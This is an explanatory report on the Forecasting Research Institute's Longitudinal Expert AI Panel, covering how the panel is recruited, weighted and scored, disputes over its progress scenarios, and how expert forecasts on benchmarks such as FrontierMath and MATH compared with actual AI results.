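# Repeated expert panels on AI benchmark progress since 2025

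## Expert panels, benchmarks and the record of low forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey in which AI researchers, economists, people from the AI industry and policy specialists forecast what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has run it since June 2025. The same experts answer each month, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", who did outstandingly well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some questions concern benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. When LEAP began, forecasters were already known for underestimating benchmark results. Surveying the same people repeatedly may show whether they learn from such errors.

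### What it means to forecast a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers.

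The state-of-the-art score is the best result that any AI system has achieved by a given date. It can only go up, and one strong release from one company is enough to raise it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that the language model GPT-3 scored about 44% on the MMLU benchmark in 2020. By 2024 several leading models had passed 86%, close to the score of about 90% that human experts achieve. A benchmark is called saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates good systems from better ones.

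Benchmark forecasters predict the state-of-the-art score on a future date, and careful ones give a spread of values instead of one number. On the open forecasting site Metaculus, 75 people forecast the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset (2021) by the start of 2025. Their final combined forecast gave a 25% chance of a score below 92.9%, a 50% chance of a score below 95.1% and a 75% chance of a score below 97.2%. These are quantile forecasts, and the median serves as the central forecast. The result was 94.8%, only 0.3 percentage points below the median, but the question stayed open until the day of the outcome, so the last forecasters had almost nothing left to predict.

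A question's resolution criteria, the rules for settling it, can matter as much as the technology. The best MATH score that counted in June 2023 was 69.6%. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but this didn't count because the question's rules barred calculators. A machine that can try a thousand candidate answers doesn't have to solve the problem. A forecaster therefore has to guess how good the systems will be, whether anyone will run the test and publish the score, and whether the score will satisfy the rules.

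### Four ways to collect forecasts

In the simplest design, researchers survey a group once and report the answers. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran an open questionnaire of this kind on what would happen in 2025, and 421people filled it in. Researchers can later check the answers against events, but they can't tell how opinion changed in the meantime.

Another design is to ask new people the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares two surveys, taken a year apart, of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The expected date for machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Such shifts are hard to interpret because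 they may reflect changed minds or different respondents. Grace and colleagues also included more conferences in the second survey, though they saw no notable effect of this on opinion.

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came close to this by recontacting in 2019 some of the researchers who had answered a 2016 survey. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for AI forecasts. In their comparison, the date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" moved from 2062 to 2076, although respondents now expected many smaller milestones sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced LEAP in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and describe it as the first continuous panel of AI experts.

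Open platforms such as Metaculus and Hypermind let anyone register, choose questions and revise a forecast at any time. Their forecasts respond quickly to news, and Sarma and colleagues credit them with a strong record on well-specified short-term questions. Between 2020 and early 2026, Metaculus users' median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 to roughly 2033. The group of users also changed over that period, so some of the shift may reflect who joined.

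Only a panel reliably shows how individuals change their minds. If the median forecast for a benchmark rises from 30% to 40% between two surveys, everyone may have raised their forecast by ten points, or a minority may have raised theirs a lot while the rest kept theirs the same. If the surveys sampled different people, perhaps no one changed their forecast at all. A steady median can also hide individual changes in opposite directions. Forecasting platforms keep individual histories too, but only for users who choose to come back, and those users are likely to be the ones with something new to say.

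An FRI study outside LEAP illustrates what individual records add. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability that human action would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results of a relevant laboratory trial. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their forecast, nine raising it and 30 leaving it unchanged. These counts do not isolate a cause, because the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts and had three months to think.

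### When low forecasts amount to a bias

Systematic underestimation means that, across many questions, outcomes exceed the central forecast more often than chance would explain. A standard check is to calculate F(s), the probability a forecaster gave to a score of s or lower, where s is the score AI systems actually reached. For a well-calibrated forecaster, F(s) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half the values should exceed 0.5 over many questions. A forecaster who tends to guess low will have too many values near 1, while an overconfident forecaster will have too many near both 0 and 1.

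One bad miss is weak evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will see an outcome above their 99th percentile on about one question in a hundred. How surprising a miss is also depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. Suppose two people both expect a score of 50%, but the first gives a one-in-four chance to anything above 75% and the second gives the same chance to anything above 55%. If the score turns out to be 76%, both forecasts were equally low, but only the second person has reason to be very surprised.

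Counting misses can also mislead, because one new model can raise scores on half a dozen benchmarks in a week. A forecaster who failed to foresee that model will be wrong on all of them, so six such misses provide little more information than one.

In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, and in 2023 it published an analysis of them. Of 111 questions, 69 had clear outcomes by then. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, as the outcomes were spread evenly across the forecast distributions. Sorting the questions by type, however, showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators. The analyst cautioned that nobody else had vetted the results thoroughly. Most of the questions also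 came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT, so the analysis is evidence about an earlier period. Still, it suggests that the low forecasts had something to do with benchmarks in particular.

### The record that LEAP inherited

The most striking early underestimate came from a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind predicted the state-of-the-art score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025, competing for prizes of $5,000 per question. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark and somewhat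 slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

The MATH forecast of 12.7% has two excuses, though I would not give either much weight. Hypermind's software limited how wide a spread forecasters could enter. Also, Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed, so a day earlier the forecast would have looked slightly too high.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software without any such limit. The actual score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

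The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) own evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence community, and the rest earned the label on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record is mostly in geopolitics. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, yet after four months of discussion neither group had materially moved the other's views on existential threats, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

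By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
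| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are most naturally read as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. On that reading, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50% in the long run. If the four questions were independent, bad luck would produce an average of 24.6% or lower about one time in 25, and 9.7% or lower about one time in a thousand. But the same few years of progress in language models drove all four results, so averages this low were more likely to occur by chance than those odds suggest. The evidence that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated is still strong. It is weaker for the experts, whose 43.5% on QuALITY was not far below 50%.

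The MATH question also shows that forecasters can raise their estimates and still underestimate progress. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Most had not taken into account Minerva's result, which came out that summer. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with those Metaculus users made a year later. The Metaculus users saw a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the level to which the superforecasters had given 5%, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the equivalent level. For the levels to which the experts had given 5%, the Metaculus users' estimates were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU.

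Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Still, the typical individual did not beat either of two crude rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

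The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

In a second study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, and 57 virologists helped to develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants expected AI to reach that level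 only after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. This is one benchmark, and the experts knew biology better than they knew AI, but an error of at least five years is hard to explain by ordinary uncertainty.

Forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work, where they overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. In the trial that Parry and colleagues used, 153 novices attempted the steps involved in reconstructing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, at 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%. Together with the virology test results, this suggests that people may underestimate how fast scores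 rise and overestimate what an untrained person can do with a high-scoring model.

The best evidence against a general rule that forecasts are too low comes from the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes on five benchmarks. Four outcomes exceeded the forecasts, but two did so only slightly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, on a scale where 1 marks a human expert baseline. The forecasts were clearly too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%), and too high on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified (88% against 80.9%).

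These respondents had the advantage of forecasting only about a year ahead. Some had also already seen the largest surprise, because the announcement of o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened. They were self-selected, mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But respondents who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks about as well, so enthusiasm alone does not explain the result. The respondents still underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, forecasting $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

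The tournament scores came out in September 2025, after LEAP had begun. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cited them a few months later, when a new model quickly overtook the panel's forecast for a programming benchmark. LEAP's experts resemble the tournament's specialists more than the AI Digest's volunteers, because FRI sought out prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, regardless of their views on the speed of AI progress.

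## How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

FRI built LEAP by listing prominent experts and inviting them, then adjusted the results for differences between those who accepted and those who didn't. In each round, or "wave", panelists answer five or six forecasting questions for a fee and a chance of prizes. Murphy and colleagues described the design in November 2025, after the first three waves.

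### Who is on the panel

For each of the four expert groups, FRI drew up a sampling frame, a list of the people it could invite.

The computer science list began with the 200 most-cited authors on AI, 100 highly cited researchers earlier in their careers, and lead authors of papers that reviewers rated highly at two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Most of the economists were frequently cited authors on technology, growth and AI, and others were members of a standing panel of prominent US economists. From industry, FRI sought the main contributors to the strongest AI models and a random selection of technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it randomly chose up to five researchers from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

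FRI also invited the people on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 12 of them joined. Invitees could recommend others, and FRI asked each for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, to avoid recruiting only like-minded people.

The original lists held 1,773 names. To get enough participants, FRI expanded them to 4,013:

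| Group | People on the expanded list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel has 339 experts, and most of the other 59 probably came through recommendations. The full panel includes 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry professionals and 68 economists, grouped by current job.

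The 7% response rate would not matter much if the people who accepted were like those who didn't, and they were fairly similar in prominence. The top-cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for all those invited. Twenty of the 76 industry panelists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. FRI invited 67, and 60 took part. Most of the 1,400 members of the public had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies, so they are probably more diligent than the average American. FRI later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree to balance the group.

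FRI checked whether the public's forecasts differ from the experts' because many of the public respondents are careless. It could do this for 832 of them, who had made short-term forecasts in an earlier project. On 68 LEAP forecasts about AI progress, the more accurate half expected less progress than the less accurate half in 28% of cases and more in 22%, with no clear difference in the rest. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to push the public's forecasts in one direction.

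### Weighting the answers

The experts who accepted differed from those on the original lists. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target. Many in this movement worry about advanced AI. FRI counted people as having ties if they worked on AI safety or if their employer had received funding linked to the movement. Staff of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the target.

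FRI corrects for such differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Everyone starts with the same weight. To bring the Effective Altruism group from 28% down to 14%, the analyst halves the weight of its members and raises everyone else's by about a fifth. The analyst then more than doubles the weight of lab staff to bring them from 8% to 18%. This moves the Effective Altruism group off its target again, because some people belong to both groups, so a computer repeats the adjustments until all the shares are close to their targets.

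FRI also adjusts for age, experience, gender, continent and education, and gives each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight. In the first wave, the results were close to the targets:

| Characteristic | Target | Respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
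| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Weighting made little difference to the forecasts. For each one, Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians and divided the gap by the standard deviation of the individual forecasts. The typical gap was zero in all three waves. The largest was a noticeable 0.38 standard deviations, but the headline results stayed the same.

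This is reassuring about the characteristics FRI measured, but respondents may still differ from other experts in ways FRI did not measure. If the lab employees with the most aggressive forecasts are too busy to answer surveys, giving more weight to the lab employees who do answer would not recover the missing views. It would also make the results depend more on a small group, since 8% of 339 experts is only about 27 people.

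The problem may be worse for questions about AI capabilities, because several panelists skip questions they have inside information about. Someone who has seen an unreleased model's test scores has good reason to skip a question about them, but is also the most likely to know the answer.

Weighting also can't correct for how FRI compiled the original lists. FRI chose people by citations, employer and reputation, and 60% of those listed live in North America. The weighted results reflect the forecasts of the kind of expert FRI set out to find, and a different definition of expertise could give different results.

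### What panelists do and what they earn

For each question, panelists see background information, past data and the rules for settling it. They enter their forecasts by typing numbers or dragging points on a chart, and they explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

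Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, although they spend about twice as long, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. Panelists can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. FRI keeps its criteria for judging explanations secret so that panelists can't write to please the judges.

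FRI removed two experts and 35 members of the public who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. It also corrects impossible answers. For example, the best score on FrontierMath was 19% when the first survey opened, and a record can't fall, so FRI raised any lower forecast to 19%. It discards inconsistent answers, such as a 25% value higher than the 50% value. FRI corrected or discarded fewer than 1% of forecasts for these reasons.

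Giving all panelists the same background information helps busy people answer sensibly, but it also makes their errors more alike. For example, panelists forecasting how much of Americans' working time would involve generative AI saw a current figure of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the starting figure is too low, many forecasts may be too low as well, and taking the median won't remove the error.

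### Probabilities, quantiles and single numbers

LEAP uses three main kinds of question. In one kind, panelists give the probability that an event will happen, such as AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by a given date. The Millennium Prize Problems are a set of famous problems in mathematics.

Panelists usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for a quantity such as a benchmark score. For other questions, they give a single number, such as the percentage of panelists who will hold a certain opinion in 2030.

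When FRI reports what "the median expert" expects on a quantile question, it takes each expert's 50% value and finds the middle one. There are several ways to describe the spread around that figure, and they are easy to confuse. The question about working time shows the difference. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and Murphy and colleagues give three ranges:

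- **9% to 30%** is the range of the middle half of experts' central forecasts. It measures disagreement between experts.
- **9% to 28%** runs from the median of the experts' 25% values to the median of their 75% values. It shows how uncertain a typical expert was.
- **7.3% to 34.6%** covers the middle half of a combined distribution, which includes both disagreement and individual uncertainty.

FRI builds the combined distribution by fitting a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers and then mixing the curves. Across all quantile questions in the first three waves, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

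LEAP typically asks for nothing beyond the 75% value, so the ends of these curves depend on which curve FRI chose. This matters when an outcome is much higher than expected. If an expert's 75% value is a score of 60 and the actual score is 90, the expert thought such a result unlikely, but the three numbers don't show whether the expert gave it a 10% chance or a 1% chance.

### Why honest forecasts score best

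FRI uses proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For probabilities it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, but 0.25 if they report 90%.

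For quantiles, Murphy and colleagues use the S-score, which they describe as identical to "pinball loss". Let *q* be the forecast, *y* the outcome and *τ* the quantile, written as a fraction such as 0.75. The penalty is:

- *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below the forecast

At the 75% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too low and 0.25 for each point it is too high. The penalties are reversed at the 25% quantile and equal at the median.

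Here is an invented example. Ana thinks a benchmark score will be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 80, and considers all five equally likely. Her honest 75% value is 60, because that is the lowest score with at least a 75% chance that the result will be no higher. The table shows her penalty for three possible answers:

| Actual score | Penalty if Ana enters 50 | Penalty if Ana enters 60 | Penalty if Ana enters 80 |
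|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Ana's honest answer has the lowest average penalty, and this holds generally. Raising her answer by one point adds 0.25 to her penalty if the outcome is below her answer and subtracts 0.75 if it is above. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as she thinks there is more than a 25% chance of a higher outcome. She should stop when that chance falls to 25%, which is her 75% quantile.

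FRI scores single-number forecasts by their squared error, so a forecaster's best answer is the average of the outcomes they consider possible, weighted by probability.

These rules reward honesty only if prizes rise steadily with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large prizes go to the most accurate forecasters, a panelist may do better by gambling on an extreme answer. They left the full method for calculating prizes to a later publication. The incentive to answer honestly is probably also weaker for questions about 2030 or 2040, since nobody can win an accuracy prize on them for years. And a scoring rule can make people report their beliefs honestly without making those beliefs more accurate. An expert who expects slow progress maximises their expected score by giving a low forecast.

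### How questions are settled

Where possible, FRI settles questions with outside data. For the FrontierMath question, it uses scores from Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. Only the three original levels of difficulty count, because Epoch was adding a harder fourth level when the survey opened. If Epoch changes the original problems, FRI will pay for a test on the old ones. If Epoch stops reporting results, FRI will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. FRI can also adjust or reject a score if a model did much better because it had seen the problems in training.

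Where no suitable data exist, FRI plans to have the panelists estimate the current value on the due date and to use their combined estimate as the outcome. This lets FRI ask more questions, but it also means that the forecasters help decide whether their own forecasts were right. A blind spot shared by the panel may affect both the forecast and the outcome.

FRI is also studying ways to reward people based on how their answers compare with other panelists' answers, for questions with no outside standard. It did not use these methods to settle any question in the first three waves.

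Forecasters sometimes misunderstand questions despite careful rules. In the third wave, FRI asked how much lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI teaching tools, but dropped the question from its analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

### The dispute over the progress scenarios

A question in the first wave caused more lasting trouble. FRI described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

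- **Slow progress:** AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and write novels that publishers would accept with normal editing. Self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
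- **Rapid progress:** AI can match or surpass the best people in most fields. It can do years of research in months or less and write a prize-worthy novel.

Panelists then forecast what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress and that panelists had no option for less. Household robots were their best example. Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, though their question had more detailed conditions than LEAP's scenario. The critics also worried that calling such a future "slow" would lead panelists to treat it as the minimum and expect more progress.

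One of the white paper's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply answers the complaint that there was no option for less progress, but the descriptions may still have influenced people's answers. FRI could test this by giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

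The other objection concerned how FRI reported the results. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panelists had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. A commenter on FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

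A panelist's forecast of the vote can differ widely from the probability they assign to rapid progress, as two invented panelists show. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. He expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, so his best forecast of the vote is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or 21.5%. Carla thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise, so her best forecast is 22.5%. Their forecasts are almost the same, though Carla considers rapid progress two and a half times as likely as Ben does. The forecast vote share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the forecaster expects the whole panel to agree and be right.

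FRI accepted the criticism and changed the wording. The corrected text of *Introducing LEAP* states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI defended the question itself because it wanted a forecast it could eventually score. Asking about the panel's opinion also prevents one stubborn person's view in 2030 from deciding the outcome.

The new wording accurately describes the question but can't change how panelists understood it. If FRI's own researchers confused a vote share with a probability, some panelists probably did too, and at least one superforecaster said that he had. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions. It is weak evidence about how likely experts thought rapid progress was, and I would not use it to compare them with the leaders of AI companies. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, because they are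 about scores that someone outside the panel will measure.

For the later report *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers Wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked panelists to forecast outcomes such as life expectancy assuming either slow or rapid AI progress. Panelists don't have to predict a vote, so that part of the objection no longer applies. The objection to the slow scenario may still apply, because if its description is similar to the original, the "slow" forecasts already include the effects of considerable progress, and the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts doesn't show the full effect of AI.

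### Keeping the panel together and asking again

A panel can show how people change their minds only if the same people keep answering. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third.

These percentages seem to describe all participants, not just experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered that survey. If the number of experts had fallen by 23%, about 360 would have answered the first survey, but only 339 took part in any of the first three waves. The number of experts therefore can't have fallen by more than about 18%.

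The white paper's figures for each group imply that about 263 experts completed the third wave, a fall of 5%, compared with 4% for all participants. Policy specialists had the highest dropout rate, at 7.2%, and economists the lowest, at 1.7%.

About 78% of the experts who had ever taken part were still answering in the third wave. That is a good result for a demanding survey, but the figure covers only the first few months. The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 10 from 16 June to 7 July 2026, and its summary gives median forecasts but not the number of respondents. If people who expect slow progress drop out sooner, the median will rise even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing only people who answered both times removes this problem, although they may still differ from those who left.

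FRI planned from the start to repeat some questions every year, beginning in the panel's second year. It also planned to show panelists how accurate they had been and how others had answered. This feedback could help them improve, but it would make it harder to tell why a forecast changed. Murphy and colleagues also see repetition as a chance to improve unclear questions. That is sensible for future forecasts, but if the wording changes, a different answer may not reflect a change of opinion.

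The first repeat came in Wave 8, when panelists again forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI had told panelists in the first wave that it would never settle this question, because the answer was a matter of judgement. Repeating it can show whether opinions changed, but not whether they became more accurate.

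## The panel's capability forecasts compared with what happened

Five of LEAP's questions are about AI's capabilities in difficult mathematics, the Millennium Prize Problems, competitive programming, forecasting and long software tasks. FRI can check the answers to these, unlike the answer to the question about AI's impact on society. By early December 2026, only one deadline had passed, but AI had already exceeded several of the forecasts for later dates. Faults in the tests and gaps in the rules make it hard to tell by how much.

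### FrontierMath

In Wave 1, between June and August 2025, FRI asked its panel to forecast the highest accuracy an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Of the problems counted, a quarter are at the level of a strong undergraduate (Tier 1), half need serious graduate-level knowledge (Tier 2) and a quarter need a specialist (Tier 3). The baseline was OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 19%.

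The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public's medians were lower, at 27%, 38% and 50%. Superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts', according to Murphy and colleagues.

For most of the autumn, the experts' first forecast looked slightly too high. Google's Gemini 2.5 raised the record to 29% in August, and it was still 29% when the white paper came out in November. By the end of December it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey. That is very probably the right figure for LEAP's question too, which excludes the harder fourth tier. It corresponds to solving 118 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, and no whole number of problems would produce it if Tier 4 were included.

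The result was almost ten percentage points above the median expert's forecast, though a typical expert gave a score this high slightly more than a one-in-four chance. The median of the experts' 75th-percentile forecasts was 41.3%, compared with 35% for the public. Under LEAP's scoring rule, the experts' three median values would receive a total penalty of about 9 points, and the public's about 16.

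Scores kept rising in 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The second group has only 53 problems, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

More seriously, much of the test was wrong. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a new version a month later. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in Tiers 1–3, together 43% of the original 300. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5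 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The record on the corrected problems is therefore at least 12 points above what the median expert expected by the end of 2030.

Part of the jump from 50% to 87% must come from the corrections, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the stored answer is wrong. If none of the 128 faulty problems was solvable in its original form, the highest possible score was about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro was already close to it. The actual maximum was probably higher, since some corrections may have changed a problem's wording without changing its answer. But Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which predates the corrections, found that models had solved only 57% of the problems even once.

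This makes FRI's promise to pay for a test on the original problems awkward, because even a perfect mathematician might score only about 60% on that version. The experts' forecast of 55% for 2027 could then prove about right and their 75% for 2030 much too high, even though AI has become far better at these problems than they expected. If such a test is impossible, FRI will turn to outside experts.

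The corrected version is better for judging the forecasters. Someone who expected a score of 75% can't have thought that two-fifths of the problems were faulty, so the forecast assumed a sound test. On the corrected version, AI passed the median expert's 2030 forecast more than four years early. It also passed 70%, the median of the experts' 75th-percentile forecasts for 2027, but it has not passed 93%, the equivalent for 2030.

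### A Millennium Prize Problem

In Wave 2, from 18 August to 15 September 2025, panelists gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems by then, without AI. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The medians for superforecasters and the public were similar. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

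In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The answer to the panel's question, in its ordinary sense, is therefore yes. The proof came a little over a year after the survey and more than a year before the first deadline.

Under FRI's rules, the answer is "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. FRI counts the help as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and probably could not have been produced without AI.

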